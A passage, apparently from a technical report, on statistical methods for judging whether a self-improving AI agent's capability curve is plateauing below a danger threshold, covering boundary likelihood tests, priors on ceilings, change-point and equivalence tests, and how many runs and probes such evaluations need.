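An interval's finite end can also reflect the limit of the data or of the search. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), one interval for a parameter of growing cell clusters ended exactly at the largest cluster observed, which suggested that the data limited the parameter from one side only. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 100% for the mathematics run on one benchmark, the highest value their procedure allowed. For the other run, on a coding benchmark, the same scores gave a ceiling of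 48.5% when plotted against computing time and 38.0% when plotted against training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that their fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits.

### When one curve is the limit of another

To test whether adding a ceiling improves the fit, evaluators often double the difference in log-likelihood between the models with and without it and compare the result with 3.84. The theorem behind this threshold assumes that the simpler model lies in the interior of the larger model's parameter space and that every parameter of the larger model is well defined there, but either assumption may not hold for learning curves.

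The logarithm is the limit of the bounded power laws as the ceiling goes to infinity, so it lies at the edge of that family. If growth is truly logarithmic, noise will make about half of all long records bend slightly upwards relative to a logarithm. In those records, no bounded curve fits better than the logarithm, so the test statistic is zero. These zeros lower the correct 5% threshold from the usual 3.84 to 2.71, and an evaluator who uses 3.84 will miss some real ceilings. An evaluator can avoid this problem by fitting the one-parameter family that contains both bounded and unbounded power laws, because the logarithm (c = 0) is an interior point of that family.

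The 3.84 cutoff can also reject the simpler model too often. This happens when an evaluator compares an exponential approach, A − D·e^(−kt), with no growth. Without growth, D is zero and the rate k has no effect on the curve. Searching over many values of k gives the curve many chances to match noise, so the statistic exceeds 3.84 more than 5% of the time even when there is no growth. Models with a change point have the same problem, since the date of a break means nothing if there was no break. In these cases it is safer to simulate perhaps a thousand records from the simpler fitted model, fit both models to each, and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the one observed.

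### What the prior on the ceiling does

A Bayesian analysis avoids the chi-squared threshold, but it needs a prior distribution for the ceiling. Where the likelihood is flat, the result is determined by that prior. Suppose an agent's time horizon has reached 60 minutes, and the data exclude ceilings below 70 minutes but fit all higher ones equally well. The probability that the ceiling lies below 120 minutes then depends only on the prior. It is 38% if the prior is uniform from 70 to 200 minutes, 5% if it is uniform from 70 to 1,000, and 20% if it is uniform on a logarithmic scale from 70 to 1,000.

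The Bayes factor also depends on the prior. If an evaluator doubles the range of a uniform prior on the ceiling by adding values that fit badly, the average likelihood of the bounded family halves, and so does the Bayes factor in favour of a ceiling. Adding very high ceilings to a bounded power law moves the Bayes factor comparing it with a logarithm towards 1, because those curves are nearly logarithms, provided that the priors on the other parameters match. A Bayesian claim about a plateau should therefore come with results under several priors, including one that allows ceilings far above the observed level.

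### A comparison that later data could check

The fullest published comparison of this kind comes from a training run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor). Every 100 training steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curves to scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and checked them against the second half of the run.

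One candidate was the bounded power law, R = A − D/C^B, where R is the pass rate, C the computing time and A the ceiling. The other was the log-sigmoid, which they call a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and C_mid the computing time at which half of the total rise is complete.

| Hours used for the fit | Ceiling, power law | Ceiling, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
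| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The run levelled off near 0.65. Khatri and colleagues call the power law's estimated ceiling of 1.0 "clearly incorrect" and report that the power law gives the right ceiling only when they fit it to late scores, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 hours. The sigmoid's estimate hardly changed, and a fit to the entire run gave 0.655.

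Since both curves close the last part of the gap in the same way, the disagreement comes from the beginning of the run. The parameters that Khatri and colleagues give for the large run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70) imply the following progress:

| GPU-hours | 1,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total rise | 3% | 21% | 93% | 98% |

Plotted against the logarithm of computing time, the sigmoid bends upwards and then downwards, while a bounded power law can only bend downwards. The bounded power law that best fits S-shaped data is therefore nearly a straight line, with a very high ceiling. This probably explains why the ceiling estimate was 1.0, and why it fell to 0.74 without the slow start.

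The table also shows that the forecast had little left to predict. By the end of the fitting window, the run had completed about 93% of its rise, and the second half added less than 5% more, at most about 3 points of pass rate. The other forecasts were similar. For a larger model, the researchers fitted the sigmoid up to 16,000 hours and checked it at 45,000; for several shorter runs, they fitted up to 8,000 and checked at 16,000. Based on the published parameters, the larger model and the standard recipe had both completed about 90% of their rise when the forecast began. These forecasts correctly predicted the last part of a curve that had already bent, but they are not evidence that a sigmoid can find a ceiling before the bend.

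Three details of the design limit the comparison further. The search for the sigmoid's ceiling covered only values from 0.45 to 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. The limits did not create the estimate of 0.645, which was stable and well inside that range, but the search could not show whether a ceiling above 0.80 fitted almost as well. The researchers also give a margin of ±0.02 for the ceiling, based on three smaller runs. That margin covers only variation between runs, assuming the sigmoid is right, while the choice of curve moved the ceiling by 0.1 to 0.35. Finally, they report the power law's ceilings but not its forecast errors at 100,000 hours, which matter because a curve with an absurd ceiling can still predict the next doubling fairly well.

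These results concern training, in which each step changes the model's weights. The experiment does not show that a sigmoid is the right curve for an agent that collects notes while its weights stay frozen, and such an agent's gain can even fall. In both cases, though, curves with very different ceilings can fit the same scores.

### When the run cannot continue

Someone who had to stop at 50,000 hours would have had estimates of 0.645, 0.74 and 1.0, and no later scores to choose between them. They could still have refitted the curves without the earliest scores, a check that needed no new data and showed that the power law's ceiling was unstable. But stability is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because a curve can give the same wrong answer for every range of scores it is fitted to.

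In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had to choose between a sigmoid and a straight line for small models that they trained to solve chess puzzles. They concluded that one cannot reliably identify a sigmoid's ceiling unless the run is long enough to reach it. Most of their runs were too short, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of computing time and used the sigmoid only for their 20-million-parameter models, where the data determined it well enough. They derive the straight line as an approximation to the early part of a sigmoid, so using it does not imply that growth has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues likewise prove, for a simplified model of training, that both curves closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range.

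The evaluators of the running agent can test each curve by fitting it to only the first 1,000 tasks in their record and scoring its forecasts for the next 1,000. This would rule out curves that forecast poorly over one doubling of experience, and it would give some support to a forecast for 4,000 tasks. But a safety claim about 20,000 tasks needs a tenfold extrapolation. The longest extrapolation that Khatri and colleagues checked was less than threefold, and it began after the curve had bent.

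## Testing for a break or a flat stretch

Someone who says that the running agent has plateaued may have no particular curve in mind and mean only that growth changed at some point, or that the latest scores are flat. An evaluator can test either claim on the existing scores without extrapolating.

### Fitting a line with a bend

Segmented regression looks for a change point by fitting straight lines to parts of a record. If y is the score and t is experience in hundreds of tasks, the evaluator takes these steps:

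1. Fit one straight line, y = a + bt, and add up the squared distances between the scores and the line.
2. Pick a candidate change point τ and fit two lines that join there, y = a + bt + d·max(t − τ, 0). The slope is b before τ and b + d after it.
3. Repeat this for every candidate, and keep the one with the smallest sum of squares.
4. Compare the best bent line with the straight line, with a penalty for the two extra parameters, d and τ.

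The right penalty for τ depends on whether the lines must join. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) shows that the AIC penalty for a change point should be 2 where the lines join, as for any ordinary parameter, but 6 where the level may jump. The total penalty for a bent line is therefore 4 higher than for a straight one, since the bend adds a change point and a second slope. For two separate lines it is 10 higher, since the second line adds both an intercept and a slope. When Nakajima and Ninomiya reanalysed British COVID-19 infections and allowed the segments to join, some of the jumps in an earlier analysis appeared not to exist. Their derivation assumes that the level or slope changes at τ, so it does not cover a record with no change.

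### Why a searched break needs a stricter threshold

The usual threshold of 3.84 for twice the difference in log-likelihood gives too many false alarms, because τ has no effect on the line when there is no break, and step 3 picks the largest difference among many candidate values of τ. The threshold would be right if the evaluator had fixed τ in advance.

Davies (1987) derived an upper bound on the chance that a search finds so large a difference when there is no break. Let S(τ) be the estimate of d at each candidate divided by its standard error, M the largest absolute value of S, and V the total distance that S travels up and down as τ moves through the candidates. The two-sided p-value is then at most

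2Φ(−M) + 2V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the ordinary p-value, and the second is the price of the search. For 20 equally spaced checkpoints with no break, V averages about 3.5 if the evaluator tries every interior checkpoint. The bound then reaches 5% at M = 2.65, which raises the threshold from 3.84 to about 7.0. An evaluator who kept 3.84 could find a break in up to a quarter of the records that have none.

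*Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) used the Davies test to look for a bend in the relation between the period of pulsating stars and their brightness. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extended the test to linear models with errors of unknown size. Estima, a maker of econometrics software, points out that the test allows for only one parameter that loses its meaning when the simpler model is true. It therefore does not cover a search for two breaks at once.

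Hansen (1996), in *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis*, approximates the correct distribution by simulation instead. Potter had reported in 1995 that American economic growth followed different rules above and below a threshold. Hansen applied his method to American growth and found that sampling variation could explain this effect. The test in *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies* (2024) needs no simulation. Its distribution is known both with and without a break, so an evaluator can also use it to plan how much data to collect.

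None of this is necessary if the evaluator chooses which point to test before seeing the scores. For example, if the agent's log shows that its memory store filled up after 1,200 tasks, the evaluator can test for a change at that point using the ordinary threshold.

Searching for a change point has also produced false alarms in research on AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests to put models on a common scale, and includes a detector for sudden acceleration. It fits two lines to the best models over time, estimates the change point, and raises an alarm if the second slope exceeds the first by a set factor. On simulated data with moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and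 the length of the record. The paper calls the method ad hoc and recommends it only for flagging cases for closer study.

### How a smooth curve produces a break

A stricter threshold protects against noise around a straight line, but a straight line may be the wrong model. Suppose the running agent's scores at its 20 checkpoints fall exactly on the logarithmic curve L = 30 + 6 ln t. L's growth slows smoothly, with no break. The best-fitting bent line still has a change point at 500 tasks, with a slope of 2.5 points per hundred tasks before it and 0.5 after. An evaluator who compared only straight and bent lines might report that growth fell by four fifths after 500 tasks.

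With a standard error of 3.5 points per score, the misfit to L adds 4.9 to −2 ln L for the straight line but only 0.4 for the bent one. When the scores also contain noise, AIC will prefer the bent line in at least 54% of records, and BIC in at least 37%. Halving the standard error raises the figure for BIC to at least 96%. More precise data make the false break more convincing because they strengthen the real evidence against a straight line, and the bent line is the only alternative in the comparison. If the evaluator adds a logarithmic curve, that curve fits these scores better than the bent line does, with two fewer parameters.

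Even a real break would not show that there is a ceiling, because the second line in this example still rises by half a point per hundred tasks.

### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested for breaks where progress speeds up rather than slows down. Its data come from successive models released over several years, not from one agent gaining experience. One measure it uses is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the common scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

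Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined lines to 17 models that had each set a new record on the index by December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the change point and chose 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, AIC fell from 48.8 for a single line to 43.6, and BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Adding the AIC penalty of 4 back to the drop in AIC gives an improvement of about 9 in −2 ln L. This is more than the 7 required in the running example when the break date is searched for, though the comparison is rough because Epoch's points are few and unevenly spaced, and their errors had to be estimated.

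The date is much less certain than "8 April" suggests, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Either a gradual acceleration or sparse data could produce an interval this wide. Epoch AI acknowledges that it did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth, so the analysis is open to the same objection as the previous example, except that here the curve bends upwards instead of downwards. In its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI also notes that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single change point allows.

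Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed this weakness by comparing eight candidate trends:

| Trend | Formula | Possible change in growth |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | none |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | a jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or a line with one break | a new slope |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | slow acceleration |
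| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | acceleration |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | growth in proportion to the rise so far |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | growth without limit by a finite date |

The researchers used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to decide whether the piecewise trend had a break. They judged each trend by how well it forecast later models from earlier ones, mainly by its prediction error over the following six months. Their broad conclusions held for all four ways they prepared the data, which included using only record-setting models and using only the main numbered releases.

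Three of the study's four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon measured by METR (an organisation that evaluates AI agents), and an index of mathematics tests. Across these three, the reasoning split predicted best, with a jump in capability for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as steep as for other models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate. The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

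Grouping models by whether they are reasoning models avoids a search over possible break dates. But Epoch AI's earlier analysis had already linked the acceleration to reasoning models, so the choice of groups was not independent of the data. The cause is also uncertain, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time. Using data accessed in September 2026, Epoch AI again fitted a separate line to each group and found growth of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

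The study tests for acceleration, and none of its eight trends has a ceiling. The constraints on the last five also prevent them from slowing down. Only the two trends made of separate line segments could have shown a slowdown, and even they could not have levelled off gradually. The sigmoid curves that other researchers have fitted to time horizons are a more direct way to test for a ceiling.

Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models appeared, and it warns that such a short record gives little power to detect a break. Growth on that test may have been steady, or may have accelerated too little for the data to show.

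### Failing to find growth

The running agent's flat stretch raises the same problem. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the agent was still improving over checkpoints 11 to 20, from 1,100 to 2,000 tasks. They fit a straight line to those ten scores and test whether its slope differs from zero. With independent errors of size σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average of the tᵢ. For ten checkpoints one unit apart, the sum is 82.5, so a standard error of 3.5 points per score gives 3.5/√82.5, or about 0.385 points per hundred tasks.

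If the agent follows L, the true slope over this stretch is about 0.40 points per hundred tasks, barely more than one standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a zero slope only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.76. The estimate will reach that in only about 18% of records, so the test will usually miss growth that eventually takes the agent past the 60% danger threshold.

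An evaluator should therefore expect a result of "no significant growth" from this record whether or not the agent is still improving. That result supports only the weakest plateau claim, that the tests detected no growth.

### Showing that growth is small

To show that growth is small, the evaluator can use an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the slope is at least as large as some margin δ, in either direction, and checks whether the data contradict this. *A statistical test to show negligible trend* (2005) describes the method for ecologists who want to show that an animal population is stable. The method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a slope of δ or more and the other to rule out a slope of −δ or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the trend counts as negligible. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the slope lies entirely between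 −δ and δ.

The evaluator must choose δ before looking at the scores, based on how much growth would matter. Under the ecologists' proposal, a population counts as stable if it would take more than 20 years to double or halve. On a logarithmic scale, that limit is a slope of ln 2/20, or about 0.035 a year. There was significant evidence of no trend for only one of the paper's four amphibian populations.

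An assessor can set the margin for an agent from the distance to the danger threshold and the time until the next evaluation. If the agent scores 48%, the threshold is 60%, and the operator plans to run it for another 5,000 tasks before the next test, growth of 12 points over those tasks would bring it to the threshold, which gives a margin of 0.24 points per hundred tasks. A cautious assessor would choose a smaller margin because the 48% is uncertain.

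The ten checkpoints cannot support a margin that small. Their 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.385, or about 0.63 points per hundred tasks, on either side of the estimated slope. Even if the estimate were zero, the evaluator could only rule out growth at or above that rate, which would add 12 points in about 1,900 tasks. The table gives the chances of success for this margin and two wider ones, treating the standard error as known.

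| Margin (points per hundred tasks) | Largest estimated slope that passes | Chance of passing if growth has stopped | Chance of passing on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 66% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 98% | 89% |

Suppose the estimated slope equals the true slope on L, about 0.40. The 90% interval then runs from −0.24 to 1.03. The evaluator can neither show that the agent is improving nor rule out growth of one point per hundred tasks, so the result is inconclusive.

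An assessor worried only about growth can drop the test for a decline. With a margin of one point, this raises the pass rate for an agent that has stopped growing from 66% to 83%. Passing still doesn't show that the agent has reached a ceiling, because an agent on L should also pass at that margin.

The evaluator must also choose the stretch before seeing the scores. If they pick checkpoints 11 to 20 because those scores look flat, they are selecting for errors that happen to cancel the growth, and the equivalence test will pass too easily. If the flat stretch prompted the test, running it on new checkpoints is fairer.

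Errors at neighbouring checkpoints may also be related. For example, a misleading note the agent writes after 1,200 tasks can lower its scores until it corrects the note several checkpoints later. The *SAS program code to estimate regression slopes and then test equivalence* that accompanies the ecologists' paper allows for this by assuming part of each error carries over to the next observation. If half of each error carried over in the running example, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.53 instead of 0.385. The estimated slope would then have to lie within about 0.13 points of zero to pass the equivalence test with a margin of one point.

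## How much checkpoint data is needed

The running agent's 20 checkpoints have not shown whether a ceiling exists or even whether growth has become small. Before collecting more data, an evaluator can calculate how much it would take to tell two curves apart, using only the gap between the curves and the size of the errors.

### The information in a set of checkpoints

Take E, the exponential approach to 48.5%, and L, the logarithm with no ceiling. Let dᵢ be the gap between them at checkpoint i. Suppose E is true, so that each score is E's value plus an independent error εᵢ with standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood of E minus that of L is then

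Σ [(dᵢ + εᵢ)² − εᵢ²] / 2σ² = Σ (dᵢ² + 2dᵢεᵢ) / 2σ².

The errors average zero, so the expected difference is

I = Σ dᵢ² / 2σ².

If L is true instead, the same formula gives L's expected advantage. In a single record, the difference varies around I with a standard deviation of √(2I).

Over the agent's 20 checkpoints, the squared gaps between E and L sum to about 8.7. With 200 probe tasks, σ is about 3.5 points and I is about 0.36, so the wrong curve fits better in roughly a third of records. If both curves were equally plausible beforehand, a log-likelihood difference of 3 would give odds of about 20 to 1 (e³). Raising I, the average difference, to 3 takes about 1,700 probe tasks per checkpoint. Even then, only half of records would reach those odds, and the wrong curve would still fit better in 11%. Reaching those odds in 80% of records takes an I of 5.9, or about 3,300 tasks per checkpoint.

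These figures are too low because they compare E with one particular logarithm. In practice the evaluator refits the logarithm, which moves it closer to the data. The logarithm closest to E leaves squared gaps of only about 4.0, so I falls to 0.16. Reaching an I of 3 then takes about 3,600 tasks per checkpoint, or 73,000 probe attempts in all. The requirement is almost the same if L is true and the evaluator refits the exponential.

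### More tasks, more checkpoints or a longer window

The table compares ways to spend a testing budget on E and L. It treats all errors as independent.

| Plan | Probe attempts | I, curves fixed | I, logarithm refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 checkpoints up to 2,000 deployment tasks, 200 probes each | 4,000 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| The same with 400 probes each | 8,000 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| A checkpoint every 50 tasks from 100 to 2,000, 200 probes each | 7,800 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
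| 20 checkpoints spread over 4,000 tasks, 200 probes each | 4,000 | 2.5 | 0.90 |
| 40 checkpoints up to 4,000 tasks, 200 probes each | 8,000 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Doubling the number of probes doubles the information, while doubling both the window and the number of checkpoints multiplies it by about ten. Spreading the same 20 checkpoints over twice the experience gives more than five times the information with no extra probe attempts. This is because E has nearly leveled off by 2,000 tasks while L keeps rising, and the formula squares the gap between them. Before refitting, that gap is 0.2 points at t = 20, 3.7 at t = 40 and 7.8 at t = 80.

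The longer window requires the agent to complete another 2,000 deployment tasks, and it helps less when the bounded curve flattens slowly. For H, the bounded power law with its ceiling at 69.9%, doubling the window from 20 to 40 checkpoints only triples the information for distinguishing it from a refitted logarithm, from 0.14 to 0.42.

Statisticians have also studied where to place the measurements. In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov proposed fixing one curve and choosing the points that maximize the difference between it and the best-fitting version of the alternative. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) gives explicit solutions for some simple curves. In a small simulation in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013), such designs made tests between models more powerful.

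For E and a logarithm, with checkpoints allowed from 100 to 2,000 tasks and 4,000 attempts in total, this method allocates about 1,080 attempts after 100 tasks, 2,000 after 300 and 920 after 1,100, which raises I from 0.16 to 0.45. But it places no checkpoint between 1,100 and 2,000 tasks, because it relies on the assumed shape of E's early growth. An agent that started with copied notes could have a different early curve, and the plan would then test the wrong feature. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) notes that such designs can be very sensitive to wrongly guessed parameters, and averages over several guesses instead. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) adds that they usually have too few measurement points to estimate every parameter of the larger model. An exponential approach can pass exactly through almost any three scores that rise and slow, so fitting it to three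 checkpoints wouldn't show whether the curve is right.

A more flexible approach is to choose each measurement after seeing the earlier ones. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* uses this approach to reproduce an example by Cavagnaro and colleagues, in which an experimenter picks the delay before a memory test to distinguish exponential from power-law forgetting. Agent evaluators have an advantage here because they can return to a saved checkpoint and test it again.

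### What simulations show about estimating a ceiling

Separating two curves can require different data from estimating one curve's ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) simulated logistic growth observed at different stages. When only the growth rate and starting size were unknown, observations from the early and middle stages gave tighter estimates than the same number spread over the whole curve. When only the growth rate and ceiling were unknown, the same early and middle observations gave an extremely wide confidence region.

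Other simulations also show that the early part of a logistic curve reveals little about its ceiling. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, 22 observations from the first five days of simulated cell growth were not enough to identify the maximum size. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that the pattern reverses after the midpoint, where the data depend strongly on the ceiling and hardly at all on the growth rate.

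*Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. In Monte Carlo simulations of several epidemic growth curves, the available data identified the parameters of all of them. But the paper tested each curve on the outbreak it fitted best, so the simulations show that the right data can identify a ceiling, but not that the first half of a record is enough. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) points out that growth models can match observations closely while some of their parameters remain very uncertain, so a close fit to the observed scores doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of the ceiling either.

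Sometimes no amount of passive observation is enough. In *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, Liu, Maini and Baker (2025) describe a population of cells with an unknown division rate, death rate and carrying capacity (the population the environment can support). Only two combinations of these three quantities affect the growth curve, so even perfect measurements cannot separate them. One remedy they study is changing the carrying capacity for part of the experiment and observing the population under both conditions.

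An evaluator could copy an agent whose performance looks flat at a saved checkpoint and give one copy more storage. If that copy starts to improve, storage was probably limiting it. If both copies stay flat, the evaluator has ruled out limited storage as the explanation but has not shown that the agent has reached a ceiling.

### Four sources of noise

The calculations so far treat σ as one number that falls as the evaluator adds tasks. It has at least four parts, and only some of them shrink that way. The following formula simplifies a model from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) and adds a term for differences between runs:

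Var(average score) = σ²_task/N + σ²_attempt/(R·N·K) + σ²_grader/M + σ²_run/R.

Here N is the number of probe tasks, K the number of attempts per task in each run, M the number of graders and R the number of independent runs.

Task sampling is the error from testing on these 200 tasks rather than another 200 of the same kind. Attempt noise arises because an agent may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated the two across many models and tests and found that success rates on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average score. Under that distribution, each source contributes half of the single-attempt variance, p(1 − p). The running agent's 3.5 points would therefore consist of about 2.5 points from each source, since the squares of the two errors add.

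Direct measurements on coding agents agree fairly well with this estimate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling temperature ten times each on 500 software tasks. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, or about 2.4 points on 200 tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning differed by a few words after 93 identical tokens (word fragments), which led the agent to search for files differently and to succeed in only one of the runs. At the median noise level, detecting a two-point difference between two agents took about 9 runs of each, and a one-point difference took 36.

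Attempt noise often comes mostly from some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Extra attempts are most useful on these borderline tasks, but a task that is borderline at one checkpoint may be easy at a later one.

Grader error matters when a language model scores the answers. Messing studied 141 answers to safety prompts, scored by a panel of three models. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between graders about particular answers added another 16.7%. Adding tasks does not reduce the variance from the choice of grader. In the safety test and a second application, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The problem is milder for a growth curve if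 the same grader scores every checkpoint, because a constant bias shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. But the bias may change if a provider updates the grading model halfway through, or if the agent's notes lead it to write in a style that one grader scores higher.

The fourth source is differences between whole runs. Two copies of the same agent can store different lessons and then behave increasingly differently. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two memory systems, each run three times on web-browsing tasks. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, it rose from 2.0 points without memory to 3.3 with one of the systems. If the ordinary noise stayed the same, differences between memories contributed about 2.7 points.

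These figures are rough, because with three runs the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The mechanism is easier to establish. When a map site failed to load, some agents estimated distances with a geometric formula, occasionally got the right answer, and stored the formula. The earlier an agent stored it, the more often it used it later. Task order also affected scores. One memory system raised the average score on one benchmark by 1.5 points in the original order, which happened to put many easy tasks first, but in shuffled orders the score was 4.5 points lower than without memory.

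### Why more probe tasks cannot replace more runs

Suppose differences between runs contribute 2.7 points of error and attempt noise contributes 2.5 points on 200 tasks. This example leaves out task sampling because every checkpoint uses the same probes. One run tested on 200 tasks has an error of about 3.7 points. Testing it on 2,000 tasks reduces the error only to 2.8, and adding more tasks can never bring it below 2.7. Testing ten runs on 200 tasks each takes the same number of attempts as testing one run on 2,000 tasks, but reduces the error to 1.2.

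*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) shows an extreme case of variation between runs. Coding agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored each result on a million flights that the agents never saw. The scoring error was about 0.0005 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, more than 20 times as large. The researchers estimated that they would need between 39 and 113 runs of each agent to tell the agents apart. These agents kept no memory between runs. In agents that do, lasting differences in memory would add to this variation.

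Whether differences between runs count as noise depends on the claim. If the claim is about one deployed agent, its stored lessons are part of what the evaluator is measuring, but a single run provides only one data point for a claim about every copy that an operator might deploy.

Checkpoints within a run aren't independent samples either, because each starts from the memory left by the last. If half of a memory-related error carries over from one checkpoint to the next, 20 checkpoints give about as much information about a slow trend as seven independent ones. Testing every 50 tasks instead of every 100 would then add only about 3% more information, since the new checkpoints would largely repeat the same errors, though the extra checkpoints would still average out attempt noise.

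A mixed-effects growth model uses several runs without treating all their checkpoints as independent. For the exponential approach, the score of run r after experience t is

y = Aᵣ − Dᵣ·e^(−kᵣt) + error, with Aᵣ = A + aᵣ,

where A is the average ceiling and aᵣ is run r's deviation from it, normally distributed with standard deviation ω. The starting gap D and the rate k can vary between runs in the same way. Because each run keeps its own curve, the model avoids the distortion that comes from averaging curves with different rates. A run with few checkpoints also borrows information from the others.

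The spread in ceilings across runs, ω, can matter as much as the average ceiling. If the average is 48.5% and ω is 6 points, about 3% of runs have a ceiling above the 60% danger threshold. Ten runs would still leave a wide 95% interval for ω, from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

Statistical power for such models usually has no simple formula, so researchers estimate it by simulation. *Modeling soybean growth* varied the number of plant varieties, the number of plants per variety and how often the plants were measured, which correspond roughly to agent designs, runs and checkpoints. Because simulating every study size is slow, Ueckert, Karlsson and Hooker (2016), in *Accelerating Monte Carlo power studies through parametric power estimation*, estimate a quantity called the non-centrality parameter from a limited number of simulations and scale it in proportion to study size. Across five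 drug models, the power estimates had a bias below 1.2%.

In a test of whether a bounded power law fits better than a logarithm, each independent run adds twice the refitted I to the noncentrality parameter. The total must reach about 7.85 for 80% power at the 5% level. If H is true and all the errors are independent, the evaluator needs about 28 runs over 2,000 tasks or 10 runs over 4,000 tasks.

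A power study can greatly underestimate the data needed if it uses the wrong comparison model. *A Longitudinal Study Examining Physical Activity Habit Formation* simulated people whose habits followed an exponential approach to a limit and calculated how often a curved model would beat a straight line. That comparison suits a study of whether growth slows, but testing for a ceiling requires comparison with a curve that slows without one, such as a logarithm. The squared distance from curve E to its best-fitting straight line is about 16 times the squared distance to its best-fitting logarithm, so a power study using the straight line would estimate only about a sixteenth of the data needed.

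### Using the same tasks again

Using the same probes at every checkpoint removes much of the task-sampling error when comparing checkpoints, because an unusually hard set is hard each time. Under Wang's approximation, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints falls from about 5 points to 3.5. Repeating each task reduces the error further. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software tasks and found that the remaining task-sampling error was about a sixth of the attempt noise, so averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the total error to about a quarter of its size with one attempt.

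The task-sampling error remains, though. A smooth curve on 200 fixed tasks can look very precise even if another 200 tasks would have given a different slope, because repeated tests on the same tasks don't reveal that variation. An evaluator can estimate this error by resampling whole tasks, keeping all of each task's attempts and checkpoints together.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) used this kind of resampling to compare an agent with and without a memory system. On 50 airline-service tasks, with four attempts at each, the memory system raised the success rate by 8.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 18.5. The experiment built only one skill memory for each benchmark, so the interval doesn't include how much results would vary between separately built memories.

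Reusing probes also gives the agent more chances to learn the test. Testing copies of the agent and then discarding them stops the probes from entering its memory directly, but information can still leak if an evaluator uses probe scores to decide which notes to keep. The memory experiment guarded against this by using three separate sets of tasks for generating changes, deciding whether to accept them and running the final test.

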